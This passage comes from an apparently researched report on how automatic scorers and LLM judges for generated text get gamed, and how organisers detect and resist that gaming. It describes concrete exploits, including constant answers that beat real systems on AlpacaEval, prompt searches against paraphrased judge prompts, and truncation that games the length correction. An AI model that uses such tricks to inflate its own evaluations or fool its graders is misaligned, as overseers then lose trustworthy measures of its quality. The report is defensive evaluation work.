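| Useless summariser | 0.168 | 2.64 |

Mu and Lim found both checks useful for screening, but their figures support only the second. The useless summariser's parse score is nearly equal to BART's and higher than those of two real systems, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects those two. The useless summariser probably scores well because it copies runs of three or more words from the article, which preserves many of the grammatical relations within each run.

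The grammar-correction figures separate the useless summariser from all six real ones. A threshold of 2.4 would work here, but it comes from a single small sample and needs testing on other texts. The measure would rank the real systems poorly, because it puts SimCLS last of the six and the pointer-generator second. Mu and Lim warn that such checks may increase disagreement with human ratings.

Another way to look for unnatural text is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. For $n$ tokens with predicted probabilities $p_i$, it is

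$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Zheng and colleagues tested a filter that flags outputs with high perplexity. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an old language model, over windows of 32 tokens so that a short strange passage would stand out. They set the threshold at the highest value among the reference model's own answers, so none of those answers would be flagged. The filter did not consistently identify gamed outputs. It missed their handwritten constant answer, which had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8 percent.

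A single odd but honest answer can push such a threshold very high. A lower threshold might have caught more gamed outputs, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many honest answers it would have flagged. Counting duplicates would have caught the constant answer without a language model.

Grammar checks can also be unfair to people. For example, the test that Walsh and Ivan studied deliberately ignores spelling, so a grammar check would flag many answers that the test is supposed to accept.

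Mu and Lim expect that once a scorer accepts only grammatical sentences, gamers will look for fluent but false ones. Essay graders have already faced a similar problem with Babel, a program that writes grammatical nonsense full of rare words. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor ran more than 100,000 Babel essays through e-rater, the automatic grader of the testing organisation ETS. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5 out of 6.

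E-rater's existing measurements were enough to detect the Babel essays. Its measure of sophisticated vocabulary gave them values that did not overlap with those of real essays, but the grading formula gave higher scores for rare words. Cahill and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same measurements, and it distinguished 21,851 Babel essays from 19,409 real ones without error. Screening should therefore check for values outside the normal range, including those that seem unusually good.

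The classifier also raised few false alarms. It flagged about 0.02 percent of 434,656 real essays. The paper's summary gives the number of flags as 76, but its counts for the five tasks add up to 90. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest grade or marked them as impossible to score.

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objects that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, because no student could use the generator during a test. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write such text. The objection is much weaker for contests between text-generating systems, because their developers can run any program they like.

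### Relevance to the input and disagreement between scorers

Organisers can check relevance by comparing each output with its own input and with several other inputs. An output that fits the other inputs equally well is probably stock text. The check is weakest when the gamed text comes from the input, as Mu and Lim's fragments do.

Cahill and colleagues tried a related check that does not need the input. It averages the similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay, on the assumption that sensible writing uses related words. On four of five tasks, Babel essays had averages well below those of almost all real essays. On the fifth, where students summarised two sources, Babel essays averaged 0.093 and student essays 0.103, and the two groups overlapped considerably. A threshold that caught most Babel essays on that task would also flag many genuine student essays.

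To check for disagreement between scorers, organisers can predict the main score from several other scores and flag outputs that score much higher than predicted. Pombal and colleagues' MintAdjust already makes such a prediction for COMET. This check would flag the lone full stop, but it would probably miss the useless summariser, which scored well on both ROUGE and BERTScore.

### Memorised essays and simulated cheating

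Exam boards have had to deal with gaming for years, because a test result can decide whether someone gets a job, a university place or the right to live in a country. Some people taking the Pearson Test of English memorise a template, an essay with gaps for a few words about the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's detector for such essays.

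The detector looks for passages that closely match a list of known templates or the wording of the question, and treats the remaining words as the test taker's own. A random forest then uses the number and share of these words to classify the essay as heavily templated or not. When new templates appear, Pearson can add them to the list without retraining the model.

Human experts labelled 55 of the 106 test essays as heavily templated. The detector flagged 32 of those 55, or 58.2 percent, and none of the other 51. Some of the essays it missed contained less template text, and others used templates that were not on the list.

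These results show that the detector misses many templates, but they don't establish that false alarms are rare. It raised none in 51 essays, a sample so small that the true rate could still be as high as 5.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If only 5 percent of test takers relied heavily on templates, about two thirds of all flags would be wrong at that rate. The true rate may be much lower, and Pearson has people check a sample of flagged essays to avoid penalising anyone unfairly.

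Other researchers trained the grader itself to reject gamed answers. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, by Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tests a medical-exam grader that gives each new answer the mark of the most similar human-marked answer. The researchers simulated students who don't know the diagnosis and copy words from the question, summarise the case, or list correct and incorrect diagnoses together. They then added such answers, marked as wrong, to the training data.

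The table shows the share of gamed answers that the grader wrongly accepted. For the last column, the training data contained only the other two kinds of gaming.

| Simulated answer | No gamed answers in training (%) | Trained on all three kinds (%) | Trained on the other two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Correct and incorrect diagnoses together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

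Accuracy on real answers stayed high, with an F-score of about 0.98. The middle column is probably optimistic, because the same procedure generated both the training and the test answers. The last column better indicates how the grader would handle a new kind of gaming. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues say that training on known strategies helps the grader recognise unknown ones, and this was true of two of the three. Copying words worked slightly better than before, so training on known exploits doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

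GPT-4 had different weaknesses from the trained grader. Given 100 gamed answers of each kind, it accepted 11 percent of the copied words, 3 percent of the summaries and 1 percent of the mixed diagnoses. Using it as a second check on the trained grader might catch more gamed answers, although it wrongly accepted 6 percent of incorrect answers in a sample of 100 real ones.

All of these gamed answers were simulated, and real students may write differently. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also warn that such training must not penalise legitimate ways of answering or the wording of non-native speakers.

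### How exam boards send answers to human raters

Testing bodies usually send flagged answers to a human grader. Cahill and colleagues report that this is typical in high-stakes tests that use e-rater. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that essays flagged for repetition go straight to human raters and get no e-rater score. In some ETS tests, an essay also goes to more human raters when e-rater's score is far from the first rater's, and ETS then typically discards the automatic score. The flags also need checking, because Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* that some were more consistent than others at picking out essays the machine was likely to misjudge.

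Texas also uses people to regrade answers that nobody has flagged. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a computer would first grade all written answers on the state's school tests that spring, and people would then regrade a quarter of them. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education centre, that quarter includes answers on which the computer has low confidence and answers that are blank, very short, repetitive, off topic, in another language or mostly copied from the test material. Because it includes these flagged answers, the quarter as a whole is not a random sample. The state also needs a random sample to find out what the flags miss, and Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* used one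 to judge the computer's overall accuracy. The report found that the computer did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which supports sending those to people.

TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests, reports that human raters now check the content of every response to two of Pearson's speaking tasks. Previously, they saw only responses that the computer flagged as anomalous. Raters also see a gaming score from 0 to 1, which helps them decide how much credit to give. Most written answers still get only an automatic check for templates.

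### How many outputs to read

A contest organiser who can't read every output needs a random sample large enough that it is likely to contain at least one gamed output. If a share $p$ of a system's outputs is gamed, the chance that $n$ random outputs include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance, the organiser needs to read 59 outputs if $p$ is 5 percent and 29 if $p$ is 10 percent.

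This assumes that the reader recognises every gamed output. If a reader recognises only a share $r$ of them, the number needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pr)}$$

| Share of outputs gamed | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises 80% | Reader recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Auditors are unlikely to recognize subtle gaming perfectly. When two of Pearson's raters separately checked 4,000 responses for templates, they agreed on 77 percent. Of the responses that one rater marked as templated, the other marked about 84 percent. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt until they have seen the same wording several times. Auditors should therefore read each system's outputs together, not mixed with those of other systems.

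Organisers can choose $p$ from the size of a system's lead. If the system is 2 points ahead and an exploit could add at most 40 points to any output, gaming can explain the whole lead only if it affects at least 5 percent of the outputs. A perfect reader would then need to read 59 outputs. If the lead were 0.4 points, gaming could explain it by affecting only 1 percent of the outputs, so the same reader would need to read 299.

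If the reader finds nothing in 59 outputs, those they could recognise as gamed probably make up less than 5 percent of all outputs, but there may still be some. The organisers should also read the outputs that the automatic checks flagged, but keep them separate from the random sample, because including them would make gaming look more common than it is.

Gross exploits, such as Mu and Lim's fragments, take far less reading to spot. Reading ten outputs takes a few minutes, so there is no reason to wait for the automatic checks to finish.

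### Why a published detector becomes a target

Once organisers reject outputs that a detector flags, the detector is effectively part of the scorer, and someone gaming the scorer needs text that both scores well and passes the detector. If the detector is public, they can run it privately and submit only what passes. If it catches 95 percent of gamed texts and attempts are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 50 attempts will pass. The detector's error rate on gamed texts that weren't checked against it beforehand is therefore a poor guide to its performance against someone who can test texts on it before submitting.

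Pearson has seen this with real test takers. Each time it released a new version of its detector, the detection rate jumped, then declined as people on social media recommended different templates. Samant and colleagues withhold the rates and dates, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the rate fell after each release. Public lists of templates are also incomplete because, as TOEFL Resources points out, some students pay for personal templates that never appear online.

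Keeping a judge's prompt secret helps only if the prompt is hard to approximate. Zheng and colleagues tested a plan to keep the real prompt private and publish paraphrases of it. They searched for a constant answer using four paraphrases, then tried it on the real prompt with Llama-3-8B as the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 92.1 percent, compared with 95.4 percent when they had the real prompt. They did not test a prompt with a completely different layout, or one for which the organisers publish nothing similar.

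A random sample for human reading is harder to prepare for, provided the organisers draw it after systems submit their outputs. Someone trying to inflate a score may know that a person will read 59 outputs, but not which ones.

Detection can be worthwhile even when it doesn't last. Samant and colleagues noticed that after Pearson introduced its detector, more online videos told test takers that a template alone won't earn a high score and that they must write about the topic in correct English.

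## Choosing a scorer designed to resist inflation

Screening deals with gamed texts after a scorer has overrated them. A developer can also choose a scorer that rewards gaming less. Researchers have built such scorers in several ways, but some of these scorers agree much less with human ratings than an LLM judge does.

### Scoring shared information

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. Suppose someone sees a summary and a reference and has to guess whether both describe the same article. Specific summaries make this easy, while vague ones give little to go on. Take the best possible guesser, and subtract the share of independently drawn pairs they call "same" from the share of matched pairs they call "same". The result is total-variation mutual information:

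$$I(X;Y)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\left|\,p(x,y)-p(x)\,p(y)\,\right|$$

Here $X$ is the generated text and $Y$ is the reference. The first term is the probability of drawing the two from the same task, and the second is the probability of drawing them independently.

In a simple example, every reference is the single word "cricket" or "weather", equally often. A summariser that always names the right topic agrees with every matched reference and with half of those drawn independently, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Switching the topic in a random fifth of the summaries lowers it to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Mutual information stays at 0.5 if every summary is instead translated into French, because the guesser can translate the summaries back.

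No rewriting can raise the figure above 0.5 without another look at the article or the reference. This is the data-processing inequality. For any such rewriting $\sigma$,

$$I(\sigma(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

The inequality holds because anyone with the original text could rewrite it themselves, so the rewritten text can't help them guess better, even if it adds filler, polish or a confident tone.

### The statement-level scorer

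Nobody can compute that sum for real texts, because there are far too many possible texts, so a scorer has to estimate it. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, had a language model play the guesser by asking it whether two whole texts came from the same source. Xu and colleagues found that smaller questions usually work better. Their scorer splits the matched reference into claims, does the same with an unrelated reference, and asks a model whether the generated text supports each claim. The score is

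$$S(x)=\frac{\text{matched claims supported}}{\text{matched claims}}-\frac{\text{unrelated claims supported}}{\text{unrelated claims}}$$

Suppose an article is about a council closing a bridge. Its reference contains four claims, and so does the unrelated reference, which is about a new hospital. The filler is a sentence about officials expecting further developments, and a lenient model labels it as supporting one claim in each reference.

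| Text | Matched claims supported | Unrelated claims supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Filler alone | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| Honest summary plus filler | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The whole article, copied | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

The filler adds nothing to the score, whether alone or attached to a real summary, because the subtraction removes any increase it caused. This works only if the unrelated reference is the same kind of text as the matched one. If the unrelated reference were a film review, only the matched reference would support a stock sentence about officials, so the subtraction would not remove the increase. Xu and colleagues therefore drew unrelated references from the same class or topic where a dataset had such groups, and averaged over four of them to reduce noise.

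A constant-answer system scores zero on average over the test set, even if its text causes the model to judge claims incorrectly. The model's input is only a text and a claim, with nothing to identify the matched reference, so a text that makes the model accept every claim scores 1 − 1 = 0. By this arithmetic, the constant answers that beat real systems on AlpacaEval would gain nothing here.

In the last row of the table, however, a copy of the article gets full marks even though it is useless as a summary. The scorer checks only for the reference's claims, not whether the rest of the text is relevant, true or well written. Xu and colleagues tried no manipulation like this, so anyone who adopts the scorer for summaries should test this case.

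### How much a manipulation can gain

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, while a scorer only estimates it. Suppose the average score is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true value, for the original texts and for every manipulated version. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S(\sigma(X),Y)]\;\le\; I(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\;\le\; I(X;Y)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon$$

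The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step is the inequality itself. A manipulation can therefore raise the average score by at most twice the estimation error. If the true value is 0.60 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the original texts score at least 0.55 and the manipulated ones at most 0.65. That is a gain of up to 0.10, which could reverse the ranking of two systems that are 0.02 apart.

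Xu and colleagues give no value for $\varepsilon$, and measuring it would require the true information, which nobody can compute. They also concede that the error may be large when a manipulated text is unlike anything the model handles well.

Such unfamiliar texts matter less for the statement-level scorer than this suggests. If the references are drawn at random and the test set is large, its expected score can't exceed the true mutual information, however badly the model answers, because the best possible guesser would do at least as well as the model. A manipulation can then raise the score by at most the amount by which the scorer undervalued the original texts.

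That amount may be large, though. A rewrite that adds no facts can still make the existing ones easier for a model to recognise. Xu and colleagues suspect that this happened with GEM, an earlier scorer that measures how much more probability a language model assigns to the reference when given the generated text. GEM's scores for conference reviews rose by 0.07 standard deviations when a model rephrased and reorganised the reviews.

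The guarantee disappears if the rewriter has new information. Someone with leaked references can copy them and support every matched claim. A rewriter who knows the task, for instance because they have the source article, can add facts missing from the original summary. Some of these facts will improve the summary, but the scorer gives a useful detail the same credit as one a reader would rather skip.

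### What resistance cost in agreement

The table compares three mutual-information scorers with BERTScore and an LLM judge. The first four columns give correlations with human ratings of individual texts. The last two give the number of failures in the degradation and manipulation tests described earlier.

| Scorer | Peer grading, set 1 | Peer grading, set 2 | SummEval | MedAESQA | Degradation (of 37) | Manipulation (of 30) |
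|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole-text | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
| BERTScore | −0.133 | −0.063 | 0.252 | 0.166 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also answers the questions inside the statement-level and whole-text scorers. It failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none inside those scorers, so their resistance comes from how they use the model.

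The whole-text scorer's clean record is weaker evidence that it resists inflation than the statement-level scorer's is. The whole-text scorer failed 15 degradation tests, probably because a summary with half its sentences missing is still easy to match to its article. If its score barely changes when sentences are removed, it may also barely change when they are added.

The statement-level scorer missed only three degradations, all of them texts that a model had rewritten from weak context. Its scores did not rise significantly for these texts, whereas some judges' scores rose by more than a standard deviation. The scorer also does reasonably well under the stricter standard of an equivalence margin. On the first peer-grading set, filler raised its average by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.11. That result passes with a margin of 0.2 but narrowly fails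 with a margin of 0.1.

The new scorer correlates with human ratings better than ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore on every dataset except SummEval. Xu and colleagues call its correlation competitive, which is true against those three metrics but not against LLM judges. Across four judges and four datasets, it wins one of 16 comparisons, against GPT-4o-mini on medical answers. On SummEval its correlation is 0.208, about half of the judges' 0.400 to 0.477.

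Noise explains some of this gap, because the model's answers, the splitting into claims and the choice of unrelated references add randomness. But even if noise made up half the variance of the scores, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.208 to only about 0.29. Ranking systems by their average scores over a test set would remove much of the noise, so the gap may be smaller at the system level. Xu and colleagues report no system-level correlations.

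The theory also doesn't ensure a useful score. One of the twelve designs they compared estimates the same total-variation information from a model's seven-point ratings of support. Its scores had a correlation of −0.396 with human ratings on the second peer-grading set.

The zero in the last column covers only the fixed list of manipulations, because no one searched for changes that would raise this scorer's results.

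### Earlier tests of the whole-text scorer

Robertson and Koyejo had already tested the whole-text version, using GPT-4o-mini both as the guesser and as an ordinary judge. They wrote instructions for about 30 kinds of writer per task, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. They measured how often the scorer rated a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one faithful and one deficient text (a rate of 0.5 is chance). The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts, before and after four changes to their surface form.

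| Change | Whole-text scorer | Judge with reference | Change in whole-text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | – |
| Letters switched between upper and lower case | 0.707 | 0.598 | +0.070 |
| New formatting with inserted tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | +0.077 |
| Constant padding | 0.759 | 0.649 | +0.029 |
| Markers at regular intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 | +0.113 |

The scorer was still better than the judge at telling good pairs from bad ones. But its average score rose after every change, and only the rise from padding was within the margin of error, so the scorer would have failed three manipulation tests by Xu and colleagues' standard. The tags and markers are computed from the context, so two texts about the same post can receive matching ones, which effectively gives the rewriter new information. Changing the case of letters adds no information, so that rise must be estimation error.

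Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test texts packed with source details just to increase their overlap with other texts. Their guarantee does not cover such texts, or the copied article in the toy example. The scorer was also nearly useless on peer reviews, with a result of 0.544.

### Recovering agreement by fitting to human scores

A developer can recover some of a resistant scorer's lost agreement with human scores by fitting the scorer to them. Lu and colleagues did this for peer grading, where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review is treated as correct. A language model turns the reviews into a list of points, such as whether a proof's base case is correct, and records whether the student agrees, disagrees or doesn't comment on each one. The scorer then gives credit for each point under a proper scoring rule.

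Choosing the proper rule closest to the instructor's scores in effect gives more weight to the points instructors care about. This fitting raised the correlation with instructor scores from 0.294 to 0.717, compared with 0.554 for an LLM judge. Before fitting, the rule's squared error was more than twice that of giving every review the average score.

The rule has an advantage over the judge in this comparison, because only the rule was fitted to these instructors. The data also contain only about 23 reviews per assignment, and the rule has six adjustable values for each point, so anyone using the method should measure agreement on reviews left out of the fit.

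Under the fitted rule, a student who has learned nothing about the homework still can't expect to score higher than by writing "I don't know", even if the language model misreads the review. This guarantee requires a trusted review of each piece of work, which few text-generation contests can obtain.

### Entailment-based scorers

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) takes an older approach, building scorers from models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. For translation, it averages the probability that the output follows from the reference and the probability that the reference follows from the output. The statement-level scorer checks each claim in a similar way, but it also subtracts a score computed with an unrelated reference, which MENLI does not do.

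Chen and Eger tested whether scorers rate a sound paraphrase higher than a near-copy of the reference that contains an error, such as a wrong name, number or negation. In one case, BERTScore gave 0.980 to the paraphrase and 0.982 to a near-copy that referred to George W. Bush as "she". The entailment scorer gave the paraphrase 0.951 and the near-copy 0.000. The table shows averages for translation.

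| Scorer | Correct preferences (%) | Correlation, single translations | Correlation, systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 34.3 | 0.425 | 0.774 |
| BERTScore | 65.3 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| BLEURT | 74.8 | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa model | 85.0 | 0.451 | 0.756 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa model | 86.6 | 0.439 | 0.770 |

The entailment scorers agree with human judgments much less than BLEURT does on single translations, but almost as much at the system level. They perform at about chance on fluency errors such as typos.

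Mixing the two kinds of scorer worked better than using either alone. Giving entailment a weight of 0.2 raised BERTScore's correlation on single translations by about 4 percent and its accuracy on the error tests by about 24 percent. If we ignore the rescaling that puts both scores on the same range, the paraphrase in the example would get 0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.951 = 0.97, and the copy with the wrong pronoun would get 0.79. Mixing BERTScore with other standard scorers helped little or not at all.

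Chen and Eger report a 15 to 30 percent improvement in adversarial robustness. But their tests measure whether a scorer notices errors, so they are closer to degradation tests than to tests against someone trying to raise the score. The best weight on entailment ranged from about 0.2 for translation to 0.8 for summaries. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small by current standards and the tests included no LLM judges.

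### Controlling for length

If developers know what a judge wrongly rewards, they can estimate its effect and remove it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for long answers. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability of winning a comparison from three terms:

$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\big(\text{system}+\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)+\text{instruction}\big)$$

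Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge prefers longer answers. The corrected win rate is the prediction with the length term set to zero. For example, if the system and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the correction lowers the probability of winning from 55 to 40 percent.

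Before the correction, instructions to be concise or detailed moved the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview between 22.9 and 64.3 percent. Afterward, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also seems to have improved agreement with people. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07).

The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. An older GPT-4's ranged from 21.6 to 33.8 percent, though some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, because a detailed answer can be better than a brief one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length limits and found that its corrected win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending only on the length requested.

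The length correction can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. Penalising large values of $\phi$ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate. The constant answers described earlier also gained from the correction because they were short.

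Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could handle other features, such as the use of lists. But someone has to identify and measure each feature first, so the method can't protect against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

### Combining several scorers

A panel of LLM judges adds less protection than its size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated. By the variance formula given earlier, $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges,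 which makes them worth 3.51.

Adding more judges of the same kind could raise these values to at most 2.6 and 4.9. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Both papers studied ordinary items, not texts optimized against a judge.

Chen and Eger's mixtures suggest that a second scorer helps more if it works differently from the first. If the scores are averaged, a very high one can make up for a low one. If they are instead put on a common scale and the lowest is used, anyone gaming the system has to inflate every score. A lone full stop would then fail because ROUGE gives it zero, although Mu and Lim's useless summariser would still do well. But a good text would also fail whenever one scorer undervalues it.

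### Which scorer for which use

Agreement with people should determine the choice of scorer for ranking ordinary systems whose developers did not use it. That usually means an LLM judge, with a length correction if some systems produce much longer texts than others. The statement-level scorer agrees with people too little to be the main scorer here. It also costs more to run because, with four claims per reference and five references, it needs 20 yes-or-no answers for each text, while a judge gives one grade.

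A public leaderboard needs more protection, because entrants gain from a high score. Organisers could rank systems with a judge but admit only those whose statement-level score is close to that of systems they trust. This would exclude systems that give the same answer to every input, even if the judge scores them highly. It would not stop entrants from embellishing real answers, so organisers should also have people read the outputs of any system that ranks much higher by the judge than by the statement-level scorer. They would also need to keep the references secret so that entrants can't copy them, and limit the length of outputs so that entrants can't copy out the source. A chat benchmark without references could use answers from models outside the contest in their place.

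None of these scorers has enough evidence behind it to justify using it as a training reward. LLM judges are the riskiest choice, since simple rewriting already raises their scores. The statement-level scorer is a better candidate, but a model trained on it would probably learn to include every detail in the source, so the developer should limit length and add a separate check on fluency and false claims. Before training, the developer can run the re-ranking test on the combined reward, which takes less compute than training. During training, people should keep rating samples from successive checkpoints.

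## Reporting scores so that others can check them

A results table shows which system scored higher, but not whether the developer used the scorer to build the system, how many versions the developer tried, or what score the scorer gives worthless text. The system's developer, the scorer's author and the leaderboard's operator each know part of this information, and the table in this section lists what each should publish.

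| Who | What to publish | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every scorer used to filter data, train, choose checkpoints or re-rank | One scorer, or two related ones, both shaped and graded the outputs |
| Developer | Results on held-out scorers | A gain that only one scorer registers |
| Developer | The number of versions tried | A lucky version presented as an improvement |
| Developer | All test outputs | Stock answers, padding, the wrong language |
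| Developer | Human ratings, with the sample size and instructions | Inflation that all the scorers share |
| Scorer's author | Scores of useless systems | High scores for text with no content |
| Scorer's author | Results of degradations and manipulations | Rewards for filler, or no penalty for lost information |
| Scorer's author | An optimization test with human ratings | A score that keeps rising while quality falls |
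| Scorer's author | The model version and full prompt of an LLM judge | A change in the judge that looks like a change in the systems |
| Operator | Limits on submissions and accounts | Systems fitted to the test set by trial and error |
| Operator | Scores of withdrawn variants | Winners picked from many private attempts |
| Operator | Which runs the operator carried out | A ranked system that differs from the released one |
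| Operator | Which ranks rest on human ratings | Automatic ranks that readers take for human ones |

### How often papers publish such evidence

The largest count comes from Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 on open-ended text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1 percent of these papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025. Over the whole period, the share that used human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. Among translation papers, it was 26 percent.

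Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 433 also had human ratings, but only 254 (about 37 percent of the 679) compared the two. Many of the 179 papers that had both kinds of rating but did not compare them could have done so with almost no extra work, since 76 percent had used both to measure at least one of the same qualities.

These figures depend on a language model's reading of the papers, which agreed with human readings on 89 percent of a sample of 90. Even if all the errors were in the same direction, the true share would be between about 30 and 45 percent.

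After allowing for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so judges aren't simply replacing people. Using a judge in place of people is a less common fault than using both without reporting whether they agree.

Papers are also vague about what their scores measure. In a sample of 50 that researchers read by hand, only 6 percent specified which quality each of their metrics was supposed to capture. The survey did not measure how often developers name the scorers they tuned against or how often anyone tests a scorer for inflation.

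### A re-ranking study that separates its scorers

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) set a good example for developers in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They measured how much re-ranking improves translations, using five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, seven language pairs and up to 1,024 candidates for each text.

The researchers used COMETKiwi-22 only to choose the translations and evaluated them with six other scorers: BLEU, chrF++ (a relative of chrF), COMET-22, xCOMET, MetricX and a newer learned scorer called Remedy. Four bilingual raters also judged 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size, and the researchers released the results. Readers can therefore see which scorer influenced the outputs and how many texts people read.

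The table shows the average human ratings out of 100. The human reference translations got 73.49.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.71 | 62.24 |
| 7 | 44.66 | 67.42 |
| 14 | 60.22 | 69.84 |
| 32 | 67.14 | 73.02 |
| 72 | 69.42 | 74.58 |

Re-ranking helped at every size, so for this language pair the gains on the learned scorers were not just inflation. But Tan and colleagues also claim that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one. Readers can check this claim against their table, which contains ten such comparisons. The smaller model wins seven, two of them by less than half a point, and loses three.

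They report no confidence intervals. If the difference in rating per segment had a standard deviation of, for illustration, 20 points, the margin of error for 50 segments would be about 5.5 points. The smallest model's 16.5-point gain would far exceed that margin, but the largest model's 5.2-point gain would fall within it.

Nobody rated translations made with any number of candidates between 1 and 1,024. In the six language pairs with plenty of training data, BLEU and chrF++ stopped rising at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while scores from the learned scorers kept rising. Quality as judged by people may have peaked early too, and human ratings at 32 candidates would have helped to settle whether it did.

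The precautions failed on Icelandic, the only language pair with little data. Scores from all the learned scorers rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The models had begun mixing Chinese into their Icelandic. In one example, the COMETKiwi score rose from 0.30 with a single candidate to 0.80 for the best of 1,024, which was almost entirely in Chinese.

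Four held-out scorers therefore all showed an improvement that anyone glancing at the text would have rejected. Pombal and colleagues found that a scorer related to the one used for selection can share its errors, and COMET-22 is closely related to COMETKiwi. The study shows why developers should publish the outputs as well as the scores, and spend some of the rating budget on the language where the scorers disagree most.

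Human ratings need the same care in reporting. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers agree little on what counts as human judgment or how to collect it. A developer should say who the raters were, what they saw, what instructions they had, how many texts they read and how often they agreed.

### What to publish with a scorer

People who develop scorers should report the results for useless systems, controlled changes and an optimization test in the same table as the usual correlation with human ratings. They should also report a separate correlation for each quality the scorer is meant to measure. In the studies that Yang and colleagues examined, LLM judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was about 0.4 or lower.

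For an LLM judge, the published scorer has to include the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the rule that turns the model's reply into a score. In a 2025 comparison of 15 attack methods on 12 models, Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A robustness result therefore applies to one model with one template, and a developer who rewords the prompt needs to run the tests again.

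A company may also change or withdraw the judge model. Authors can prepare by keeping a few hundred outputs with their original scores. If a new version of the judge gives those outputs a different average score, its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

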